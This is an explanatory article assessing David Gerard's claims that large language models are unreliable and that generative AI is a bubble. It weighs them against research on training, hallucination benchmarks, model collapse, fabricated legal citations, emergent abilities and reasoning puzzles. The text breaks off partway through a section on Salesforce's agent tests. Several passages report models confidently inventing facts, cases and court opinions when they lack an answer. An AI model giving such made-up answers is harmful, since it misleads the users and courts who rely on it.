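# David Gerard's case that large language models are unreliable and generative AI is a bubble

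## Who is David Gerard, and what does he argue about AI?

David Gerard (born 1967) is an Australian writer and Unix system administrator who lives in London. He became known as a critic of cryptocurrency, and in 2023 he began criticising artificial intelligence (AI) too. He has run a site about it, Pivot to AI, since June 2024. He mainly criticises large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next piece, and its makers usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. LLMs are one type of generative AI, which produces text, images, sound, video or code.

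Gerard thinks these systems are unreliable and will stay that way. He doesn't think they are close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work. He also thinks the money going into them has created a bubble, a period in which assets sell for far more than their later earnings can justify.

### From blockchain to chatbots

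Gerard describes part of his day job as keeping track of new technologies "and advising against the bad ones". He has also worked as a music journalist and been a volunteer spokesman for Wikipedia. His first book, *Attack of the 50 Foot Blockchain* (2017), shares its name with his crypto news site and covers bitcoin, its rival Ethereum and the blockchain, the shared ledger that records cryptocurrency transactions. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars review work they admire, praised the book's research and counted Gerard among the most prominent sceptics in a field full of hype. His second book, *Libra Shrugged* (2020), is about Facebook's attempt to launch a currency. In March 2021 he wrote for *Foreign Policy* about non-fungible tokens (NFTs), blockchain entries that people buy as proof of owning a digital item.

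Gerard did some of his crypto reporting with Amy Castor, a freelance technology writer with 103 articles listed on her Bitcoin Magazine author page, *Amy Castor*. Castor and Gerard (2023) first wrote about AI in *Crypto collapse?* on 3 June 2023. Crypto news had gone quiet and, they joked, half the industry was pivoting to AI anyway. They published a second AI post on 12 September 2023, under the series title "Pivot to AI". Gerard wrote the 11 April 2024 instalment alone because Castor was busy.

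The separate site opened on 22 June 2024 with a post titled "Is this thing on?". The show notes in *Explore every episode of the podcast Pivot to AI* still link to that post, and to video versions of posts from March 2025 onwards. There is also a podcast edition. Both writers made the 2023 arguments, and the site was also a joint project for a while. Stilgherrian, an Australian podcaster who interviewed Gerard in October 2024, introduced him as its co-editor. In *The 9pm S-Bend of Technology with David Gerard*, a second interview from February 2026, Stilgherrian wrote only that Gerard "produces" the site, and the podcast now has only Gerard's name on it.

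### "The same grift"

In June 2023, Castor and Gerard argued that AI was "the same grift" as crypto, and often the work of the same people. They pointed out that the crypto investment firm Paradigm had expanded into AI. Sequoia Capital, which had once published a glowing profile of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed crypto exchange FTX, had devoted its home page to AI. IBM had folded its failed blockchain unit into the unit for Watson, an earlier AI product that they also considered a failure.

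By September, Castor and Gerard could add crypto miners, firms that earn new coins by running computers around the clock, to their examples. Ethereum had stopped rewarding miners a year earlier, leaving them with surplus video cards whose chips are also suited to training AI models. One miner, Hive Blockchain, renamed itself Hive Digital Technologies. In *Pivot to AI*, Castor and Gerard recalled a similar name change in 2017, when the drinks company Long Island Iced Tea became Long Blockchain and its shares rose 394%.

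None of this bears on whether a language model works, because investors chase whatever is rising, and the same fund can back a worthless token one year and a useful program the next. From crypto, Gerard mostly brought over a habit of asking about the money before the technology. When he and Castor discussed AI art, they dismissed the question of whether it counts as art and asked "who's getting paid, who's getting ripped off, and who's just running a grift". That approach is good for finding fraud but less good for telling a fraud from an overpriced product that does something.

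Gerard (2024), in *Pivot to AI*, acknowledged a limit to the comparison, which is that AI lacks crypto's Ponzi-like structure. People who buy a token can hope to sell it at a profit, and that hope brings people back after every crash. Chatbots don't offer their users a similar prospect of profit. This difference gave Gerard a reason to expect enthusiasm for AI to be less durable than enthusiasm for crypto, which is nearly the opposite of what "the same grift" suggests.

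In their joint post of June 2023, Castor and Gerard also argued that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to any particular technology since the term was coined in the 1950s. They listed perceptrons (simple artificial neurons), expert systems (programs that apply hand-written rules), Apple's assistant Siri, transformers, LLMs and ten others, and said these have nothing in common except the marketing label. This is a sound warning to buyers, because the success of one of these technologies is little evidence that a product based on another will work. But the claim goes too far as history. Today's LLMs are transformers, which are neural networks descended from the perceptron, so at least three items on the list are related.

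### Winters, and who pays for them

AI has been through several booms and busts, and people in the field call the low periods AI winters. Castor and Gerard say each cycle runs the same way. A new approach looks interesting and gets a few results, promoters exaggerate it wildly, and funding arrives. Then the technology turns out not to be as good as promised, and the funders leave.

They thought the source of the money was new in the current cycle. The US Department of Defense paid for most of the earlier booms, but this one was funded by venture capitalists, who buy stakes in young companies in the hope that one big winner will cover many losses. Venture investors put more than $40 billion into AI start-ups in the first half of 2023, $11 billion of it in May alone, while their total investment in start-ups fell by half from a year earlier. The Defense Department requested $1.8 billion for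 AI for 2024. This shift to private money is why they headed the passage "The AI winter will be privatized".

Castor and Gerard argue that investors moved from crypto to AI because venture funds make their money at the exit, when they sell their stake to someone else. To exit, a fund needs a good story about the company, which doesn't have to do anything useful. Crypto had made exits easy, because funds could sell tokens to the public through exchanges such as Coinbase. When that market crashed in 2022, the funds needed another story, and people believed the one about AI. But many of the new start-ups did little more than pass queries to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Castor and Gerard saw no exit for their backers except a stock market flotation, a purchase by a tech giant, or in general "a greater fool".

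This account of the funds' incentives is plausible, but the two writers offer it as observers of the crypto market and cite no investor who explains the move that way. The pattern of past winters is also incomplete evidence, because it only describes what happens to funding once a technology disappoints. To show that LLMs will disappoint, Gerard has to argue from what the models can and cannot do.

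### Four claims

Taken together, his writings on AI make four claims, and a reader can accept or reject them one at a time.

He holds that LLMs are unreliable by nature. In June 2023 he and Castor described ChatGPT as a hugely scaled-up autocomplete, which they also mocked as "spicy autocomplete". They meant that it continues a text plausibly with no concept of truth or falsity. People say that a model "hallucinates" when it presents a falsehood as fact, but Castor and Gerard argued that it produces correct answers in the same way, so the errors are not a separate fault that an engineer could find and remove. By April 2024 Gerard was calling everything an LLM produces a hallucination, though he allowed that a model is more likely to be right when its input is mostly factual.

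Gerard denies that the models reason or that AGI is near. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had argued that bigger systems with more data would reach human level. Castor and Gerard saw no reason to think that feeding an autocomplete more text would make it think like a person. In April 2024 Gerard mocked a *Financial Times* headline about new models "capable of 'reasoning'" by contrasting it with executives' admissions further down the report, such as the remark by Yann LeCun of Meta that reasoning was a "big missing piece". His close reading was good, but the report had said the models would arrive within the year, and OpenAI did launch one that September. The headline was therefore right about OpenAI's timing, whether or not "reasoning" is the right word for what the model does.

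Gerard argues that claims about AI benchmarks and agents are misleading. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models. An agent is a model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal with little supervision. He and Castor made a similar point in September 2023, when they cited a 2022 paper, "The fallacy of AI functionality", and told policy-makers to check that a system works before debating the ethics of using it. His tone was harsher by 2025, when he headlined one post "AI benchmarks are self-promoting trash" (25 February) and another "Salesforce: AI agents don't work, but we're charging 6% more for AI anyway" (18 June).

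Gerard also argues that the AI business cannot pay for itself, which seems to be the claim he cares about most. In a September 2026 interview for *The AI Scam and the Coming Crash*, an episode of the New Zealand podcast 1/200, he stressed that AI is above all a financial story and that the biggest firms' LLM business is not a viable industry. An early example was Stability AI, which makes image generators. It raised $100 million at a valuation of $1 billion, had $4 million in cash left by October 2023, and at one point could not pay its cloud computing bill.

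### How the claims hang together

In April 2024, Gerard said AI lacks a "path to profitable functionality", a phrase that combines his technical and financial complaints. He argues, roughly, that AI companies raise money by promising to replace human workers, including in jobs where details matter. Those jobs need correct output, but an LLM can only produce plausible output. On this argument, the companies cannot deliver the product their investors paid for, so the revenue will not come.

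Gerard denies that large language models reason or that scale will get them to AGI. This is his answer to the obvious objection that the next model will be better, which he and Castor mocked with the heading "Working at all will be in the next version". He uses his complaint about benchmarks and demonstrations to explain why investors have not noticed that the models are unreliable.

Gerard's argument is weakest where it moves from "unreliable" to "unprofitable", and his own posts with Castor contain evidence against that step. In September 2023 they conceded that some of these systems are "genuinely useful". GitHub told them it encourages its staff to use Copilot, its LLM-based coding assistant, and other programmers they knew found it far less work than writing routine code by hand. An unreliable tool can save time if checking its output takes little time. The same post named spam, which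 hardly needs accuracy, as the main real-world use of LLMs. Crypto is also a problem for this step, since by Gerard's account it never did much and yet kept coming back. To get from "it doesn't work" to "it will run out of money", he also needs the point that AI lacks crypto's Ponzi structure.

One can also accept the financial claim and reject the technical one, as the data scientist Max Woolf did in a passage that Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about LLMs, quoted that May. Woolf thought the providers' costs were too high to give investors a positive return, but he also thought LLMs were useful for solving problems that matter. He expected LLMs to survive even if OpenAI collapsed, because some demand for them would always remain. Scepticism about crypto does not commit anyone to Gerard's view of the models either. Molly White, another well-known crypto critic, has published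 the results of having an LLM proofread her writing on bitcoin. The model suggested a small grammatical fix, but it also flagged correct 2024 dates as probable slips for 2023.

### The daily item as a form of argument

Gerard has made most of his case since 2024 in short instalments. In the podcast edition of *Pivot to AI*, he promises "the latest foolishness from the AI bubble, every weekday". Episodes from early 2026 run six to nine minutes, and each covers a single news story, with jokes, and has its sources listed underneath. The sourcing is often better than the tone suggests. For an item of 9 March 2026 on job cuts at the payments company Block, headed "Block's AI layoffs are fake too", he listed the chief executive's announcement, the company's shareholder letter, reports from *Wired*, Bloomberg and the *Guardian*, and a LinkedIn post by an employee. A few days earlier, for an item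 on OpenAI's funding round, he used regulatory filings by Amazon and Nvidia. He also publishes corrections, including one in the show notes in spring 2026 to a figure for Meta's advertising revenue.

Work like this can establish that a particular failure happened. In 2023 two experienced New York lawyers relied on ChatGPT for their briefs, it produced fake precedents, and the judge ordered them to explain why he should not punish them. Castor and Gerard linked to the judge's order, so readers can accept the story without a statistical study. The case also disproves any claim that such failures cannot happen or that professionals will always catch them.

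A collection of failures cannot show how often they happen. The podcast had reached 333 episodes by April 2026, but hundreds of embarrassing stories could come from a technology that fails one time in three or from one that fails one time in a million and has an enormous number of users. Gerard also asks his audience for tips about foolishness, so a lawyer whose ChatGPT brief was fine would not make a story.

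Showing how often AI fails requires a sample and a comparison, which are occasionally available. Among the links for his October 2024 interview, Stilgherrian included a trial that Amazon ran for Australia's corporate regulator, in which reviewers scored human summaries of documents at 81% and the machine's at 47%. The news report of that trial came out on 3 September 2024, and the next day Gerard ran the headline "Don't use AI to summarize documents — it's worse than humans in every way". The trial is real evidence, but it covered submissions to one inquiry and dated from early 2024, so it gives limited support to a rule about all documents.

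The April 2024 post has a more serious version of the same problem. Gerard reported that hallucinations were "getting worse", a claim about a rate over time, but gave no measurements. He attributed the claim to a source he would not name and to several other people in the field who agreed.

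## Are large language models just "spicy autocomplete"?

Gerard's technical case starts from how a model produces text. In June 2023, Castor and Gerard wrote that ChatGPT "makes up text that statistically follows from the previous text". In April 2024, Gerard added that "facts" are not a type of data in LLMs, meaning that a model has no separate store of true statements. Both points support his view that the same process produces right and wrong answers. Both posts also imply that engineers cannot remove the errors, though neither says so outright.

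In the 2023 post, Castor and Gerard also concede that the tech "is interesting and does things" and that the code generated by the coding assistant Copilot "frequently works!" They then turn to Copilot's copyright problems and security holes. For the security holes, they link to a 2021 experiment by Hammond Pearce and colleagues, who gave Copilot 89 scenarios chosen for their security risks and found vulnerabilities in about 40% of the 1,689 programs it wrote.

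Working code is still a problem for the argument. A program has to get many details right to run at all, and a process that can't track correctness shouldn't manage that often. Gerard could reply that routine code is repetitive and the training data contains plenty of it. That is probably true of a lot of code, but then "autocomplete" covers everything from useless to very useful, so calling a model that doesn't help a buyer judge how useful it is.

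### How developers train a model

"Spicy autocomplete" accurately describes the first stage of training, called pre-training. An LLM works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one (usually a likely one), adds it to the text and repeats the process. During pre-training, engineers run existing text through the model and adjust its internal numbers, or weights, to make the real next token more probable. The penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The formula doesn't measure truth, so training reinforces a popular myth as much as a fact if people write it down as often.

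But ChatGPT had already gone through a second stage of training before Castor and Gerard wrote about it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, describes the method. People wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs. The researchers trained another model to predict those rankings, then used its scores to adjust the LLM. On tasks where the answer should draw only on a supplied text, the new models' answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. So OpenAI had roughly halved one hallucination rate by early 2022, using models that still produced one token at a time.

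Developers have since added reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The model attempts a maths problem or a coding task many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful sequences of tokens more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed description of its method in January 2025. After this training, the phrase "statistically follows" is much less informative, because the model's probabilities reflect what passed a check as well as what a person would probably have written next. Gerard's complaint has more force in history or medicine, where there is often no easy way to check an answer. The reward then has to come from people or other models, and both can mistake confident prose for a correct answer.

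### What a predictor can learn

A training objective specifies what training rewards, but we can't infer from it what mechanism the model will learn. A model that correctly continues "37 × 48 =" with 1,776 could have memorised the answer, or it could have learned a procedure for multiplying. If the training text contains enough different multiplication problems, memorising stops working and a model that uses the procedure is penalised less. Researchers have to test a model or look inside it to find out which one it has learned.

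In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone, without showing it a board or the rules. They could work out which pieces were on which squares from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. When they changed those activations to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to suit that board.

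Evidence that models represent truth is more mixed. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found a direction in the activations of Llama models that separated simple true statements, such as which country a city is in, from false ones. Shifting the activations along this direction made a model treat false statements as true, or true ones as false. But in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that earlier detectors of this type failed after changes as basic as adding a "not". A detector can also pick up something that only correlates with truth, such as how often people repeat a statement.

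*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, provides better evidence that some models represent whether they have an answer. The researchers found internal features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that led it to decline questions by default, and other features, active for familiar names, that suppressed the refusal. Haiku answered a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan and declined one about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers had made up. When they switched on the "familiar" features for the Batkin question, Haiku replied that he played chess. Some ordinary hallucinations seem to arise the same way, when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model lacks the relevant fact.

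That is hard to reconcile with the view that hallucination is not a separate fault, because the researchers found a specific mechanism that misfires and could trigger it deliberately. But the finding comes from one model, and they estimate that their methods gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The closest thing to a proof of Gerard's position comes from OpenAI. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues analysed facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. They showed that if 20% of those facts appear only once in the training text, a model fresh from pre-training should get roughly 20% or more of them wrong. They still concluded the opposite of Gerard, because a model can decline to answer. They blamed much of the remaining guessing on tests in which a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero.

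### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, raised the same objection to ordinary scoring when it launched AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Its main score deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. At launch in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one.

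Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the benchmark's "hallucination rate" as false answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. It measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly, not how often it gives false answers overall. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November, gave a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

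Suppose, for simplicity, that two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, leaving 400. At a rate of 59%, the first model gives false answers to 236 of those 400 and declines or partly answers the other 164. At 4%, the second gives 16 false answers.

Real models also differ in how much they get right. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and Argon 48%, and one can work out the figure for Opus 5.5 from its hallucination rate and its net score of 48, which is the percentage correct minus the percentage false. For every 1,000 questions, that gives approximately:

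| Model | Correct | False | Declined or partial | False, as a share of correct and false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 650 | 175 | 175 | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 580 | 46 | 374 | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 480 | 21 | 499 | 4% |

All of these models give some false answers, so Gerard is right if "inherent" only means that some errors will always remain. If it means that developers can't do much about them, a spread from 4% to 59% among programs that all write one token at a time is strong evidence against him. Argon's refusals are further evidence. A model that declined questions at random would be wrong about as often on the rest as if it had answered them all. Argon was wrong on about one in 24, on questions where Carbon, a stronger model, could answer only 58% correctly, so Argon must be able to distinguish fairly well between questions it can answer and questions it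 can't.

Argon's caution meant that it gave ten fewer correct answers per hundred questions than Carbon. But caution doesn't always reduce accuracy. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy.

Gerard's practical warning holds up better than his theory. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second to Claude Fable 5.2 for accuracy on this test, but when it doesn't have the correct answer, it still makes one up more than half the time. Someone who buys a model for its high overall ranking may get one that guesses very confidently. The questions are deliberately hard and test recall, so these rates don't apply directly to everyday use or to tasks like summarising a document the user supplies.

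### Were hallucinations "getting worse"?

When Gerard made this claim in April 2024, OpenAI's published figures were evidence against it. In its GPT-4 report of March 2023, the company reported that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on its internal factuality tests. A year later, the claim would have been true of OpenAI's newest models. On the company's test of questions about public figures, o3 hallucinated 33% of the time and o4-mini 48%, compared with 16% for the older o1. OpenAI attributed o3's result to the model making more claims overall, both right and wrong.

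The rates have moved in both directions since then. Google's rate on AA-Omniscience fell from 88% with Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025 to 4% with Argon a year later. Between those releases, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, but this probably explains little of the drop, since GPT-6 Astra scored 51% before the change and 50% after it. The rate then rose with the next release from each company, from 4% to 11% at Google and from 50% to 59% at OpenAI. Gerard described a general decline, but the figures look more like the result of what each developer chose to train for.

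### Training on AI output

In the same post, Gerard wrote that AI companies had run out of data untainted by earlier AI output and were now considering "the stupidest thing possible", which was to train models on the output of other models. He said this was already well known to make models "collapse into gibberish".

He was describing a real result. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues released it in 2023, and *Nature* published it in 2024 as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model further on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement data set, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process for several generations. Rare material disappeared first. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. But when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original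 data in every round, the damage was minor.

In the same month as Gerard's post, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers don't usually throw away their old data. They compared replacing the data in each generation with adding new synthetic data to everything collected before. In a simple linear model, if the data are replaced, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulate, those from generation i are 1/i of the total, so the squared error they add shrinks as 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never passes π²/6, so the error stays below about 1.64 times its starting value however long the process runs. They found the same pattern in experiments with language and image models.

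But Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues argued in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) that, in the settings they studied, making even 1% of the training data synthetic can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Much depends on whether anyone selects the synthetic data for quality.

In practice, developers do select which model output they train on. Microsoft's Phi-4, from December 2024, took about 40% of its pre-training mix from synthetic data, and it beat its teacher model, GPT-4o, on graduate science questions and competition maths. DeepSeek had an earlier version of R1 write worked solutions, discarded the wrong ones, and trained R1 partly on the remaining 600,000 or so. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers also trains a model on its own output. Gerard was right that careless recycling ruins a model, but his forecast for the industry's models was wrong because he left out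 the filtering.

### Invented cases in court

Of the failures Gerard points to, fabricated legal citations have supported his case the longest. The two New York lawyers he and Castor wrote about in 2023 received a $5,000 penalty, shared with their firm. According to Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, their filing cited at least six nonexistent decisions. When the court and the other side questioned them, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Gerard covered the courts again in an episode listed in *Explore every episode of the podcast Pivot to AI* for 7 June 2025, the day after the High Court in London warned lawyers about citing fake cases.

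The number of known cases has grown enormously since. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few where AI use was only alleged. His total rose from 149 in June 2025 to 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). It reached 1,455 in May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October, according to figures that Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, took from his site. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Matthew Lee, a barrister, keeps a separate UK tracker, which reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October, according to his *100 UK AI Hallucination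 Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

We can't tell from these totals whether the models are improving, because the totals depend on how many people use AI for legal work, how often it invents something, how often nobody checks, and how often a court notices. Use has certainly gone up. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The database grew by around 150 cases a month from December to May and again from May to October, so the acceleration of 2025 seems to have stopped, though nobody knows how many fake citations go unnoticed. It is also hard to blame particular models. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported that the filers were most often using chatbots, but Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers.

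Specialist products have not solved the problem. Many use retrieval, in which the software finds relevant documents and the model writes from them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools of this type. In April 2026 an American appeals court dealt with a lawyer who had used one such tool, Westlaw's CoCounsel, and warned that the risk remains even when a trusted legal publisher sells the tool.

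A citation to a nonexistent case is nevertheless one of the easiest AI errors to catch. The Free Law Project, a non-profit, offers a free tool that looks up whether a cited case is real, and its software for developers can check a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. Lawyers who still cite fake cases have skipped a free check, which fits Castor and Gerard's 2023 point that the big risk in AI is human gullibility.

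The subtler errors may support Gerard more than the fake cases do. Hicks describes a test of AI-written briefs by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. The cases were real, so a lookup would have found nothing wrong. Catching a needless concession takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case, and the software is supposed to save the expense of that lawyer's time.

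## Was he right about reasoning, benchmarks, agents and AGI?

If an LLM only continues text plausibly, making it bigger shouldn't make it reason, and giving it tools shouldn't turn it into a good worker. Gerard drew roughly these conclusions in a series of posts and headlines:

- September 2023, with Castor: the technology "is running out of steam".
- April 2024: every reported "emergent" ability was a coincidence or came from the training data, and the models do not reason.
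- 25 February 2025: AI benchmarks are "self-promoting trash".
- 8 June 2025: "'Reasoning' AIs fail hard if they actually have to think".
- 18 June 2025: "AI agents don't work", in the headline about Salesforce.

The three items from 2025 are only headlines, which are usually blunter than the arguments they summarize. But Gerard lists the studies behind the two June items in *Explore every episode of the podcast Pivot to AI*, so we can check those two headlines against them.

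### "Running out of steam"

In 2023, Castor and Gerard pointed to OpenAI's slow releases, with nearly three years between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and described GPT-4 as "eight instances of GPT-3 in a trenchcoat". The phrase referred to a rumour that GPT-4 is a mixture of experts, a network with several sub-networks and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. Even if the rumour was right, it was weak evidence that progress was running out. The design is now a common way to reduce the computation needed to run a large model, and DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, has 256 of these experts in most of its layers.

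Test scores also kept rising. When researchers published GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, in November 2023, GPT-4 answered about 39% correctly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3, announced thirteen months later, scored 87.7%.

Castor and Gerard had some reason to doubt that scaling alone would be enough, and a forecast limited to that claim would have done better. By late 2024, larger models and more training text seemed to be bringing smaller gains, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that pre-training as the field knew it would end. Much of the later progress came from companies scaling up reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

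### Emergent abilities

Researchers call an ability emergent if large models have it but small ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it from the small ones. Gerard described emergence as an AI suddenly becoming useful for things its makers hadn't developed it for, such as translating a language missing from its training data. "Magic doesn't happen," he wrote. At least one famous case supports him. In April 2023 a Google executive said on the television programme *60 Minutes* that a model had picked up Bengali with very little prompting, and critics soon pointed out that its training data included Bengali.

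But Gerard said this of every such claim, and cited only "Stanford, 2023" as evidence. That is apparently *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who suspected that the way researchers scored the answers was creating the jumps. Suppose a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p. If only a fully correct answer of L digits earns credit, the score is about p to the power L. As p rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the score on five-digit answers goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, which looks like a sudden leap on a graph.

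The researchers tested this on four GPT-3 models of different sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped at the largest size. When they counted wrong tokens instead, the same answers improved steadily with model size, and with more test questions even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities others had reported.

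This doesn't support Gerard's claim. He offered coincidence and training data as explanations, while the Stanford group mainly blamed the metric. They found real abilities that grew predictably with model size. "With bigger models, you get better performance," Schaeffer said in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023). The closest they came to coincidence was a warning that BIG-Bench offers so many combinations of task, metric and model family that a few could show jumps by chance. They also said they were not claiming that LLMs cannot have emergent abilities. If anything, the paper is a reason to expect larger models to be better, which counts against the argument that the technology has stalled.

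Researchers still contest how sudden the jumps are, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Berti and colleagues object that counting wrong tokens makes 2,724 look nearly right when the correct answer is 9,724. They also review newer experiments, with mixed results. Du and colleagues (2024) found jumps that survived smoother scoring, while Sun and Wang (2025) compared thousands of models and found no sharp jump on any of twelve benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained at least 200 small models at each size, varying only the random starting point. Near the threshold, the runs split into clear successes and clear failures, but the chance of success rose smoothly with size, so a single run can show a jump even when the odds change gradually. These studies concern how abruptly abilities appear, and none suggests that the abilities are flukes.

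### Do reasoning models reason?

A reasoning model is an LLM trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Gerard put "reasoning" in quotation marks in his headline of 8 June 2025 and listed two papers by Apple researchers among his sources.

In the earlier paper, *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 questions from a popular set of school maths problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, so that a model could no longer succeed by remembering the answer. They also made harder versions with extra clauses, and others with an irrelevant remark. In one question with an irrelevant remark, Oliver picks kiwis over three days and five of them are a bit small. Some models subtracted those five from the total. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the 25 models.

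| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 82 | 45 | 22 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87 | 79 | 42 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 95 | 88 | 63 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 93 | 94 | 77 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that the models match patterns from their training data and do not reason logically, which is a fair reading of the small models' results. For the strongest models, new names and numbers made little difference, and the researchers accept that the drops from that change are not significant under a different statistical test that other researchers prefer. The results with irrelevant remarks added are much better evidence for Gerard, since even o1-preview lost nearly 19 points. But o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did best on both of the harder sets, so the kind of training Gerard was mocking had already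 made this failure less common.

The other paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), came out just before his headline. The researchers compared versions of Claude and DeepSeek models with and without reasoning on four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The ordinary versions did as well or better on easy puzzles, and the reasoning versions did better on medium ones. On hard puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero. As the reasoning models approached that point, they also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for much more.

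"Fail hard" is a reasonable summary of that. Gerard's tagline for the episode, "Anything outside their training", fits less well, because the Tower of Hanoi is in many programming textbooks. River Crossing, a puzzle about getting rival pairs across a river in a small boat, fits it better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. The researchers suggested that larger versions of River Crossing are rare online.

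Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that Claude Opus mostly wrote. His best objection was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three, so the models had scored zero for failing to solve unsolvable puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirmed that some of the puzzles had no solution.

Lawsen's other objections are weaker. He argued that long solutions exceed the models' output limits. At about ten tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks. But most models failed before nine disks, which needs only about 5,000 tokens, so he had to add that models also stop early without being cut off. He also asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and they nearly always produced one. However, he ran few trials, and writing that program is a standard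 student exercise.

The scoring probably explains part of the collapse. One wrong move fails the whole puzzle, so the Stanford group's arithmetic applies again. If a model gets 99% of its moves right, and its errors are independent, it solves five disks 73% of the time, seven disks 28% of the time and ten disks almost never. Such a model is unreliable over long sequences, but it hasn't suddenly lost the ability to reason. The scoring doesn't explain why the models wrote less on harder puzzles.

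Elliot Meyerson and colleagues have since found a way round the problem, at least for this puzzle. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), they solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave a small OpenAI model the strategy, asked it for one move at a time and took a vote among repeated answers.

### Salesforce's agents

Gerard's evidence that "AI agents don't work" came from Salesforce's own researchers. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 19 kinds of sales and customer-service task, using real Salesforce software filled with the records of two invented companies. In the single-turn version, the request contained everything the agent needed, while in the multi-turn version the agent had to ask a simulated user for missing details.

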